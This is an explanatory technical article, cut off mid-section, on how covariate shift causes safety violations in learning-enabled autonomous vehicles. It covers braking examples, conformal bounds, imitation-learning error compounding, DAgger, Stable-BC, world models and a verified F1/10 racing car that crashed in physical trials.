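# Covariate shift in learning-enabled autonomous vehicles and the safety violations it causes after deployment

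## What covariate shift is and how it reaches a safety limit

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs in a machine-learning model's training data and the inputs it receives in use, where the correct output for each input stays the same. A common example is a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change, but the night images have brightness and contrast values that were rare in the training set, so good test results on daytime images are weak evidence of how the system will perform. The idea comes from statistics, and *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Zhang, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) credits Shimodaira with introducing it.

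Covariate shift matters for vehicles because cars, drones, aircraft and underwater craft now contain components that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists object detection, localisation, trajectory prediction, planning and low-level control among the tasks of these learned components, and identifies the shift from training to deployment as one reason they are fragile. Some learned components supply information to the vehicle's controller, and others act as the controller. The controller, also called a policy, is the function that turns observations or states into steering, thrust or braking commands. An error in a learned component therefore affects how the vehicle moves, and the vehicle may cross a safety limit that it stayed within during every test.

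### The definition, and a car on a wet road

Write $x$ for the input to a learned component and $y$ for the correct output. Their joint distribution factorises as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$. Under covariate shift the first factor changes and the second does not:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{deploy}}(y\mid x).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses this definition and lists ways inputs come to differ. A sensor mounting may degrade so that the camera starts to vibrate, fog may be thicker than the designers allowed for, the training set may contain too few situations that are dangerous to record, or an owner may take a car built for American roads to Britain. The paper distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift, where $P(x)$ stays the same and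 $P(y\mid x)$ changes.

A braking car shows why that difference matters. At speed $v$ and constant deceleration $a$, a car stops after $v^2/2a$ metres. If a dry road allows 8 m/s² and a wet one 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) stops in 25 m on the dry road and 50 m on the wet one. With an obstacle 40 m ahead, the car stops 15 m short of it on the dry road and hits it at about 9 m/s on the wet one. Suppose the car has a learned component that predicts its stopping distance, and a controller that holds its speed only while the predicted distance plus a 5 m margin fits into the 40 m of road in view. The engineers fitted the predictor to 1,000 recorded stops, ten of them on wet roads.

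If the car measures wetness, then $x$ is the pair (speed, wetness). The stopping distance for a given speed and wetness is the same in a rainy November as in the training data. Only the share of wet roads has gone up, say from 1% to 40%, and this is covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the covariate shift assumption natural where $x$ causes $y$, as speed and wetness cause stopping distance here.

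Take the wetness sensor away and $x$ is speed alone. The relation between speed and stopping distance is now a mixture over the unmeasured wetness $w$:

$$P(y\mid v)=\sum_{w}P(y\mid v,w)\,P(w\mid v).$$

The physics inside the sum has not changed, but the weights have, so the mean stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 25.25 m in the training data to 35 m in November. To anyone who sees only speeds and stopping distances, the relation between them appears to have changed. This case is also harder to notice. In the lecture *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, Weimer (2019) points out that where inputs cause outputs, a change in the relation cannot be observed from the inputs. Here, the car's speeds in November look just like its speeds in June.

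Dynamics have changed when the same action in the same state leads to a different result, as it would with worn brake pads or a flat tyre. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes anomalies that alter only an agent's observations from those that alter the transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of the next state given the current state and action. Hodge and colleagues give a changed coefficient of tyre friction as an example of altered dynamics. By that example, a wet road seems to be a change in dynamics, although two paragraphs ago it was treated as a change in inputs. Either label can be correct, depending on what the engineers count as part of the state. A wetness sensor makes the otherwise hidden change visible in the inputs, but the training data still contains too few wet stops.

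In practice, an engineer often cannot tell which has happened. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the starting states, the observations, the way the policy is implemented, the dynamics and the reward. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments they examine, no learning method does best under every kind of change, so a claim of robustness holds only for the kinds tested. They say that using recorded data to identify which part changed is still an open problem.

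### Safety constraints and average error

A safety constraint is a condition on the state that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance to a wall. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, divide all states into safe and unsafe ones and score a trajectory by its worst state. For a robot that has to stay upright, the score is its lowest height above a threshold during the trajectory. For the car, it would be the smallest gap to the obstacle, so a single collision makes the trajectory unsafe however large the gap is at other times.

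A state can satisfy the constraint even when a violation is already unavoidable. At 20 m/s on the wet road, the car needs 50 m to stop. If it is 40 m from the obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision.

Covariate shift does harm even though $P(y\mid x)$, which the learner estimates, is unchanged. *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2016) explains that ordinary algorithms minimise average error over the training data, so they fit best where those data are dense. Suppose one predictor for the car underestimates every stopping distance by 4 m. It never causes a collision, because the 5 m margin absorbs the error. A second predictor is exact on dry roads but also outputs 25 m for 20 m/s on wet roads, because the ten wet-road stops in every thousand barely affected its fit. Its mean error on the training data is 0.25 m, a sixteenth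 of the first predictor's, but it drives the car into the obstacle every time the road is wet.

A standard identity, which appears in *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021), gives the average error after the shift. For any error measure $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell\right].$$

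Wet roads rose from 1% of cases in training to 40% in deployment, so each wet stop counts forty times. The second predictor's mean error becomes 0.01 × 40 × 25 m = 10 m, even though the predictor has not changed. The inverse of this factor of forty, training probability divided by deployment probability, is the density ratio, which is 0.025 for a wet road. A density ratio near zero means the training data contain few examples of a condition relative to how often it occurs in deployment.

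If the training set had contained no wet stops, the identity would fail because it would divide by zero. The strict definition in *On the Use of Sparse Filtering* excludes this case, since it requires training and test inputs to range over the same domain with different densities. Engineers use the term "covariate shift" more loosely. They also call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training data do not cover it, as judged by a stated score and threshold. Such an input may lie well inside the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, waters or flight conditions in which the system is allowed to run. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a road sign so rare that a car's sign detector never properly learned it, even though the car is allowed on that road.

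Many shifts are harmless, so a shift alone does not imply danger. Weimer gives the example of a classifier that separates readings around 0.5 from readings around 2.0 with a threshold at 1. If the upper group moves to about 2.5, the classifier still gets everything right, but if it moves to between 0.9 and 1.1, the classifier gets two of the group's three points wrong. In the wet-road example, the car stops in time when the obstacle is 60 m ahead instead of 40 m, even though its prediction is wrong by half. An alarm that fires on unfamiliar inputs will therefore sometimes fire when there is no danger, and its designer has to decide how many needless alarms to accept.

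### Unfamiliar states of the controller's own making

Rain changes a vehicle's surroundings, but a controller can also steer itself into unfamiliar states when the surroundings are the same as in training. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes the loop responsible, in which a robot's actions affect the sensor data it receives next, and those data affect its next action. This is called a closed loop. An open-loop controller follows a precomputed sequence of commands regardless of what happens along the way.

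Suppose a controller copies human drivers who, on dry roads, begin to brake 60 m before a queue of traffic and slow down evenly. Halfway there, they are doing about 14 m/s. The controller brakes a little too softly at first and reaches the same point at 17 m/s. With firm braking, the car could still stop in 18 m, well within the remaining 30 m. But no driver in the data was going that fast that close to the queue, so the data contain no example of the firm braking needed. On a wet road, the car would need 36 m and could not stop in time. A shift caused by the controller and a shift in the weather can therefore combine to cause a collision, even when each is survivable alone.

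In the notation of *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), training minimises the error under $d_E(o)$, the distribution of observations $o$ in the demonstrations, while the controller's performance depends on $d_{\pi_\theta}(o)$, the distribution that its own driving produces. The correct action in each state is the same under both, so this is covariate shift. A low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success in closed loop, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, and small errors can compound over long runs. Feedback lets a robot correct a deviation, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that feedback cannot ensure that the demonstrations cover every state the robot drifts into.

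Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for cases in which one of their five parts has changed. If a policy reaches poorly covered states under unchanged dynamics, they treat that as a problem of data coverage. They would therefore classify the soft-braking car differently from the rain. The distinction matters in practice because better weather forecasts or a narrower operating domain may keep a car out of the rain but won't fix a controller that brakes too softly in sunshine.

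### The claim that training cannot cover deployment

In their closing remarks, Xiong and colleagues note that self-driving cars, underwater vehicles and drones have state spaces so large that training explores only a small fraction of them. A learned environment model is fitted to data and predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the action. They consider it unrealistic to expect such a model to represent everything the vehicle will meet. The resulting covariate shifts affect the controller, and the vehicle breaks safety constraints, often with people nearby.

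The first half of this claim is hard to dispute, but the second half is a premise that the paper's experiments do not test. They disturb simulated states by small amounts, on the stated assumption that the distribution of inputs to the controller does not change significantly. An unfamiliar state does not always lead to a broken constraint. A controller may generalise correctly to states it never trained on, or it may choose a poor command where there is enough room to avoid a violation. Covariate shift also does not explain every error in an environment model. If the model's predictions were right in training and are wrong now, the dynamics may have changed. Evidence from particular vehicles is needed to establish how often covariate shift leads to a safety violation.

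### A bound from past errors, and what it assumes

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on held-out data to compute a probabilistic bound on its next error, without assuming anything about how the predictor works. The basic version, set out by Lindemann and colleagues, computes the predictor's error on each of $K$ calibration cases that played no part in training, then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the error in position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.

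With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest error. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined set. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so within the bound. Higher targets need more data. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 calibration cases, and with fewer the method returns an infinite bound.

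The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. It means that the joint distribution of all the errors is the same regardless of their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but successive moments of one drive generally are not, because each position depends on the previous one. An engineer may therefore count a whole run as one case.

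Suppose the 99 calibration stops come from the same mix of roads as the training data, and the 90th smallest error is 2 m. The engineers could then cut the car's margin from 5 m to 2 m and claim 90% coverage. About one of the 99 stops will be on a wet road, with an error of 25 m. Because the bound is the 90th smallest error, this largest one doesn't affect it. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the average case and permits one miss in ten, and all the wet stops can be among the misses. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each input separately is impossible without further assumptions. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 99, their formula gives a true coverage that is typically between 84% and 96%.

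In November, 40% of stops are wet. The new stop is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the proof no longer applies, and coverage in this example drops to about 55%. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) say that motion planners relying on such bounds keep their guarantees only while the deployment and training environments coincide. Some conformal methods allow for limited change, but their bounds are wider. The engineers also cannot check for exchangeability in advance. According to Weimer, no test for it exists in autonomy settings, because a test would require running the same scenario again.

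### What "short of retraining" includes

Refitting the car's predictor on several hundred recorded wet stops is the obvious fix, but it takes time and money, and recording dangerous situations is itself dangerous. A vehicle's operator may also have no access to the controller's internals. Xiong and colleagues assume no such access and treat the controller as a black box. A measure counts as short of retraining if it leaves the deployed controller's weights unchanged or adjusts only a small part of the system during operation.

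Several measures qualify. The maker can narrow the operating domain, for example by forbidding driving in rain. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm when an assumption or a safety forecast fails. A shield, or safety filter, can replace a command that it classifies as unsafe, and a backup controller can take over. The car could also keep its learned components and re-estimate only the available deceleration from how the wheels grip. Engineers can also train a new component to run alongside the old controller, but a monitor or backup controller fitted to data can itself be affected by covariate shift.

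All of these have to act early. On a wet road with a 40 m view, a car travelling at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) keeps the 5 m margin, so a filter that caps the car at that speed as soon as the rain starts removes the danger but makes the journey slower. A filter that waits until the obstacle appears 40 m ahead, with the car still at 20 m/s, acts half a second too late to prevent the collision.

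## Cars that learn to drive from demonstrations

The simplest way to build a driving policy is to record people driving and train a neural network to reproduce their steering and pedal commands from the camera images. This method, called behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning and treats every recorded moment as a separate example. When the network drives in closed loop, however, each command affects the images it receives next, so successive moments are not independent.

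Suppose the demonstrators on a straight road never strayed more than 20 cm from the middle of the lane. A cloned policy driving at 20 m/s then lets the car's heading slip by one degree. The car drifts sideways at 0.35 m/s, and after a second it is 35 cm off centre, farther than any demonstrator went. It needs a slight turn back, but the training images don't include the view from this position, so the network may turn too little or the wrong way. Without a correction, a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane crosses the line about 2.4 seconds after the slip. The policy has caused its own covariate shift, as did the controller that braked too softly.

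### How the extra cost grows with the length of a drive

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis of these compounding errors. It derives an upper bound on the policy's extra cost, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. In this analysis, a drive has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that the policy picks a different command from the expert at step $i$ when the expert has driven up to that point, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates $\varepsilon$.

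Now start the policy and the expert from the same position in the same traffic, and assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. The two drives are identical until the policy first picks a different command. The probability that this has happened by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case the policy never finds its way back and pays 1 on every step from then on, where the expert would have paid nothing. With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

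$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

If $T=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, a policy that issues ten commands a second drives for 100 seconds and disagrees with the expert on one command in 10,000. Since $T\varepsilon=0.1$, at most one drive in ten contains a disagreement. Such a drive has a cost of at most 1,000, so the expected extra cost is at most 100. It reaches 100 only if all the disagreements occur on the first step. If they are spread evenly over the drive, the double sum comes to about 50, which still roughly quadruples when the drive doubles in length.

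The bound is much smaller when training covers the states the policy itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure $\varepsilon$ in those states. They compare a drive in which the expert takes over after $t$ steps with one in which the expert takes over a step earlier. The policy and the expert choose differently on that step with probability $\varepsilon_t$. If a single wrong command can add at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert drives from then on, summing over all steps gives an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=1$ this is 0.1, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

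The gap between 100 and 0.1 therefore depends on $u$. If the expert can bring the car back within a few steps, $u$ is small. If the wrong command sends the car off a bridge, the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is 100 again. The comparison also uses the same $\varepsilon$ for two different sets of states. A policy that errs once in 10,000 commands near the middle of the lane may well err more often near the edge.

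A safety constraint can be modelled by scoring a whole drive 1 if it includes a collision and 0 if it doesn't. By the same argument, a policy trained only on the expert's states adds at most $T\varepsilon=0.1$ to the collision probability, so the bound no longer grows with the square of $T$. But a guarantee of at most one extra collision in ten drives is still useless on a road. In the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, $u$ becomes the collision probability that one wrong command adds when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If this is 1%, the bound falls to 0.001. Training on the policy's own states therefore improves the collision guarantee only to the extent that the expert could prevent a collision after a wrong command.

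### DAgger collects the missing states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is a training procedure called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers train a policy on an expert's demonstrations and let it drive. The expert then supplies the right command for every state the policy reached, and the engineers add these examples to the data and retrain on all of it. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

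One test of DAgger used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. The policy steered at a fixed speed from a 25 × 19 pixel image, and each training round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off. A policy trained with an earlier method, which mixes policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Ordinary behavior cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. Falls per lap measures violations while the policy itself is driving, so this result bears directly on safety, although it comes from one track in a game.

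The same paper has a clearer example of a state missing from the demonstrations, from Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller sometimes got stuck right against one, because no demonstration began from that position.

DAgger is hard to apply to real cars because a flawed policy has to drive the car to collect examples of its mistakes, and an expert has to label them. It also retrains the controller in every round, so an operator who can't modify the controller can't use it.

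### What later theory changed

Two later results revise the older analysis in opposite directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study how the extra cost depends on the number of demonstrations, $n$. In the older analysis, the error rate per step falls roughly as $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Longer demonstrations don't lower this rate, so the bound on extra cost is about $T^2\log|\Pi|/n$, where $T$ is the number of steps in each demonstration.

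Foster and his co-authors train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the command the expert chose. They analyse whole drives instead of single steps, and their bound is about $T\log|\Pi|/n$. If $\log|\Pi|/n$ is 0.001 and $T=1{,}000$, then, ignoring constant factors, the older $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is 1,000, the largest cost possible, and the new one is 1. If the cost of a whole drive has a fixed cap, as in the collision example, the new bound no longer depends on the drive's length. The older bound is still tight for a given error per step, but with many long demonstrations that error can be smaller than the older analysis assumed.

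The improved result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the policy class contains the expert's exact policy, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, methods like DAgger can't in general improve on cloning. People don't drive so consistently, and Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's choices vary. They also expect cloning to be unstable in practice, and consider current theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain why. Their experiments used a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, not driving, and the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

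Steering angles are continuous, so a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle. If every mismatch counts as an error, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bounds above are too loose to be useful. The error must instead be measured as the distance between the two angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with this kind of error, the error in execution can be exponentially larger than the error on the demonstrations. For example, an offset of 1 mm that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 m after 200.

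Their theorem covers systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, with a smooth expert and a smooth, deterministic imitator. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner is controlling. A policy that always outputs zero would keep both systems stable but imitate the experts badly. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors grow.

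Plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. This fits the kart experiment, where additional laps did not help because they resembled the earlier ones. Policies more complex than a smooth function of the current state can also avoid this growth. One option is a diffusion policy, which draws its action from a flexible learned distribution, and another is to commit to several actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues tested these on a system designed to be hard. Plain cloning compounded its errors badly, a diffusion policy did better, and running four or eight actions at a time without checking the state in between improved the diffusion policy further. The system settled by itself, so sending no command at all beat every learned policy in the long run.

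A car's position in its lane doesn't settle like this. With the steering held straight, the one-degree error from the opening example carries the car out of its lane. For systems that can be unstable, the paper proves that errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns from expert drives alone. The constructed system doesn't show how close real driving comes to that worst case, which has to be measured.

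### Training a policy to return to what it knows

Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, change the training objective and leave the demonstrations as they are. They look at the gap $z$ between the current state and a nearby demonstrated state. For small gaps, the change over time is approximately $\dot z=Az$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the vehicle, its surroundings and the policy. If all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts, small gaps shrink. Stable-BC adds a penalty for any eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ with a positive real part to the usual imitation error between the policy's command and the expert's command $a$:

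$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\text{data}}\Big[\|a-\pi(s)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\max\big(0,\operatorname{Re}\sigma_i(A)\big)\Big].$$

In the lane example, the penalty rules out a policy that fits the demonstrations but steers the car away from the middle of the lane. Let $s$ be the sideways offset from the middle, and let the policy command the sideways speed directly. A policy that commands $-0.5s$ and one that commands $+0.5s$ both command zero in the middle, so they fit demonstrations recorded exactly there equally well. If the car starts 35 cm from the middle, after two seconds it is 13 cm away under the first policy and 95 cm away under the second.

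The researchers simulated an intersection where an autonomous car has to cross the path of a human driver. Each demonstration supplied 20 state-action pairs. They tested the policies against the same kind of driver, against one who ignored the autonomous car, and from starting positions outside the training region. New starting positions are covariate shift in the strict sense, whereas a driver who ignores the car changes the dynamics of its surroundings. Across 100 trials per condition, Stable-BC had a lower average cost than plain cloning and than a method that generates synthetic corrective examples. The cost falls as the car progresses towards its goal and rises as it approaches the other car. It doesn't measure imitation error or count collisions, so a policy with a low average cost could still have crashed in some trials.

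In this test the car had no model of how the other driver would react, so Stable-BC penalised instability only in the car's own motion, along with the policy's sensitivity to the other car's position. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a conflict, because a policy with no such sensitivity would be unaffected by the other driver's unexpected moves but would also never give way. The designer has to choose how heavily to weight each penalty, and the theoretical bound on the car's deviation still grows exponentially with time unless the sensitivity is zero.

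The quadrotor test of Stable-BC does measure collisions. A simulated drone had to cross a room with seven fixed obstacles while random noise disturbed its commands, and a flight succeeded only if the drone reached its goal without touching an obstacle or a wall. The team trained each method ten times and flew 100 tests per trained policy. Stable-BC reached a high success rate with fewer demonstrations than plain cloning or DART, which disturbs the expert during recording to get more varied data. The policy had an accurate model of the drone and its static surroundings, which a car in traffic wouldn't have. In a physical test with a robot arm playing air hockey, Stable-BC did better than plain cloning with up to two minutes of demonstrations, but plain cloning had caught up with 20 minutes. The advantage of Stable-BC may therefore be largest when demonstrations are scarce.

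World models can also let a driving policy practise recovering from its mistakes. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) train a policy together with a world model, a network that predicts the next state in a compressed internal representation. The policy issues a command, and the world model predicts the state that follows. The training objective penalises the difference between this prediction and the state computed from what the expert's car recorded next. For some steps, the policy issues its next command from the predicted state, so it practises from positions that its own commands led to. The world model doesn't run once the car is driving.

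This gives some of the benefit of DAgger without letting a flawed policy drive, and without an expert to label its mistakes. The recovery practice is only as good as the world model, though, and the model has itself learned from expert drives, which contain few of the bad positions it now has to predict. (The same weakness matters more when a world model has to judge whether a command is safe, the subject of a later section.)

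The NVIDIA team compared the policy with a cloned one of the same architecture in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On the map called Town02, the policy trained with the world model completed 80% of its routes without a crash, while the cloned one completed 30%. This closed-loop measure of collisions is the most direct evidence here that compounding errors cause violations in a simulated car and that recovery practice reduces them. The average distance driven was nearly the same, 0.9 km against 0.8 km, so distance alone would have hidden most of the difference. The comparison has no error margins, and the cloned policy also lacked the random sampling of states that the full method uses. The team reports that adding this sampling to cloning helped slightly but did not stop the drifting and collisions, and that in their experience ten times more data didn't either.

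They also took over the steering for 300 ms at a time and turned it 30° to one side. In their example, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the other policy finished the route. In other runs, their policy returned to normal driving after a push onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic. The policy did recover control, but a car on the pavement has already broken a safety constraint.

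On a map excluded from training, and in new weather, the policy scored 70.0 out of 100 on CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions. MILE, an earlier world-model method, scored 61.1 after training on almost five times as many episodes. The simulated expert that supplied the demonstrations scored 88.4. Popov and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves because the public leaderboard had closed. A second version, trained on 450 hours of real driving, also recovered from a control delay of about 250 ms in a more realistic simulator. They describe this test of changed dynamics only qualitatively.

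### Choosing the plan that no model strongly rejects

Stable-BC and the world model both act during training, so neither helps with a policy that is already in service. Robust imitative planning acts while the car drives. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, train several networks on the same demonstrations. Each network $q_k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a plan $y$ in the scene $x$. In familiar scenes the networks mostly agree, and in unfamiliar ones they tend to differ. The planner picks the plan whose worst rating is highest:

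$$y^*=\arg\max_{y}\;\min_{k}\;\log q_k(y\mid x).$$

A second term, omitted here, favours plans that end near the car's destination.

Suppose a car meets its first roundabout, and three networks rate two plans by log-likelihood. Driving straight across the central island gets −1, −1 and −10. Slowing down and following the curve gets −5, −5 and −6. The island plan scores higher on two of the three networks and on average, at −4 against about −5.3. The worst-case rule selects the curve because its lowest rating is −6, compared with −10 for the island. The variance of the ratings also serves as a warning. It is 18 for the island and about 0.2 for the curve, and a high value indicates that the training data don't determine how the plan should be rated.

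The rule works only if at least one network gives a bad plan a low rating. If all three had learned the same wrong association, they would all rate the island highly and the variance would stay low. The ratings also reflect what an expert would do, and only indirectly whether the car will hit something. The weights stay fixed during operation, but the method needs several networks that can score whole plans, so an operator with one deployed network that outputs steering angles would have to train more networks first.

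The published comparison on real data measures imitation error, the average distance between the path the planner proposed and the path the human driver took in recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Over 2,073 scenes in Boston, the distance was 3.64 m for a planner that trusts a single network, 3.39 m for one that averages the ensemble and 3.29 m for the worst-case rule. In Singapore, the worst-case rule was also slightly better than averaging, at 3.43 m against 3.48 m. The planner never drove in this test, so its errors could not compound. A 10% reduction in this distance could mean fewer collisions or no change, depending on where the remaining errors occur.

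Filos and colleagues therefore built a simulated benchmark, CARNOVEL, in which the policy does drive through unfamiliar scenes. It measures how often a car completes a manoeuvre and how well the networks' disagreement correlates with infractions. They report that their methods beat all the baselines on it. In a further variant, the car asks a human expert for feedback when the disagreement is too great and adapts to that feedback while driving. This requires an expert who is ready to respond, and the car has to ask early. In the lane example, the car would reach the line 2.4 seconds after the first slip.

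## A racing car that was verified in simulation and crashed in a real corridor

Formal verification aims to cover every possible drive, not just the ones somebody makes in a road test. A program takes equations for the vehicle, its sensors and its controller, and computes all the states the vehicle can reach from a given set of starting positions. If none of those states breaks the safety constraint, the controller is safe in the model. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied this method to a small racing car with neural-network controllers. They then drove the physical car through a corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one, and with some of the verified controllers it repeatedly hit the walls.

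### What the proof covers

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car. In this study it drove along a corridor 1.5 m wide with right-angled turns. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 laser rays. The controller received 21 of these distances, spaced 11.5° apart, and output a steering angle between −15° and 15° ten times a second. The throttle was constant, and the car's top speed was about 2.4 m/s.

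Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve such controllers in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for every step without a crash and penalised it heavily for hitting a wall. They trained six with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable.

The car's equations of motion came from a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. For speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$ and a distance of $L=0.45$ m between the axles, the heading $\theta$ changes at the rate

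$$\dot\theta=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta .$$

The sensor model calculates each reading from geometry alone. For a car in the middle of the corridor, 0.75 m from the right-hand wall, the ray pointing 46° to the right travels 0.75/sin 46° = 1.04 m, and the model returns exactly that distance. Near a corner, the model calculates which of four walls each ray hits. Anything farther away than 5 m gives a reading of 5 m.

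A tool called Verisig combines these equations with the network. It takes a small interval of starting positions and computes the range of each of the 21 distances, then the range of steering commands they can produce, then the set of positions the car can occupy a tenth of a second later. Verisig repeats this 70 times to cover seven seconds, long enough for the car to take the turn and get roughly to the middle of the next stretch of corridor. It overestimates the sets, so they contain every reachable state but also some unreachable ones. If every set stays clear of the walls, this proves that the car is safe, but if one comes too close, the car may still be safe, and Verisig has to try again with a smaller starting interval.

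Verisig proved for seven of the twelve controllers that the car doesn't come within 0.3 m of a wall during the seven seconds, provided it starts in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor, moves as the bicycle model predicts and receives exact distances. For four other controllers, Verisig had not finished after ten hours, even with starting intervals of 1 mm, and on the last one the tool crashed. None of these five failures shows that a controller was unsafe.

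Verifying each starting interval took 1 to 2.5 hours on average, and each controller needed 40 to 100 intervals. The network accounted for about a tenth of that time. Most of the work came from the sensor model, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates two cases to check, and the cases multiply with the number of rays. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 intervals for one controller, and with 61 it verified none.

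### The physical trials

The team ran each controller ten times in a corridor with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified corridor. The table shows the total number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
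| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

About 91% of runs were safe with the surfaces covered and 63% with them uncovered. A car that passed 10 cm from a wall still counted as safe, even though it broke the proof's 0.3 m constraint, so the trials may understate how often the verified property failed.

In the covered corridor, the verified controllers avoided the walls in 91% of runs and the unverified ones in 90%. The sensor model was therefore roughly right for that corridor, but the verified controllers were barely safer than the others, which is a weaker result than the strong correlation between verification and safe behaviour that Ivanov and colleagues report. In the unmodified corridor, the training algorithm made far more difference than whether a controller had been verified. One verified DDPG controller crashed in all ten runs and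 another in eight, while two DDPG controllers that Verisig had failed to verify crashed only twice each.

The difficulty of verifying a controller was a somewhat better guide to its driving in the real corridor. Five TD3 controllers were verified with starting intervals of 5 mm, and each avoided the walls in nine of its ten runs in the unmodified corridor. The two verified DDPG controllers needed smaller intervals of 2 mm, which the paper treats as a possible sign that small changes in the input alter the steering too much.

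Covering reflective surfaces narrowed the operating domain and prevented most of the crashes without retraining. The car still hit a wall in about one run in eleven, and LiDAR faults occurred even in the covered corridor.

### From a reflected ray to the wall

The published equations can be used to reconstruct how a reflection can cause a crash. Suppose the car is driving at top speed along the middle of a straight stretch. The ray 46° to the right should read 1.04 m, but it hits metal and reflects away from the sensor. The sensor detects no obstacle in that direction, and the reading jumps to 5 m. If a few neighbouring rays do the same, the scan shows a gap where the wall is solid.

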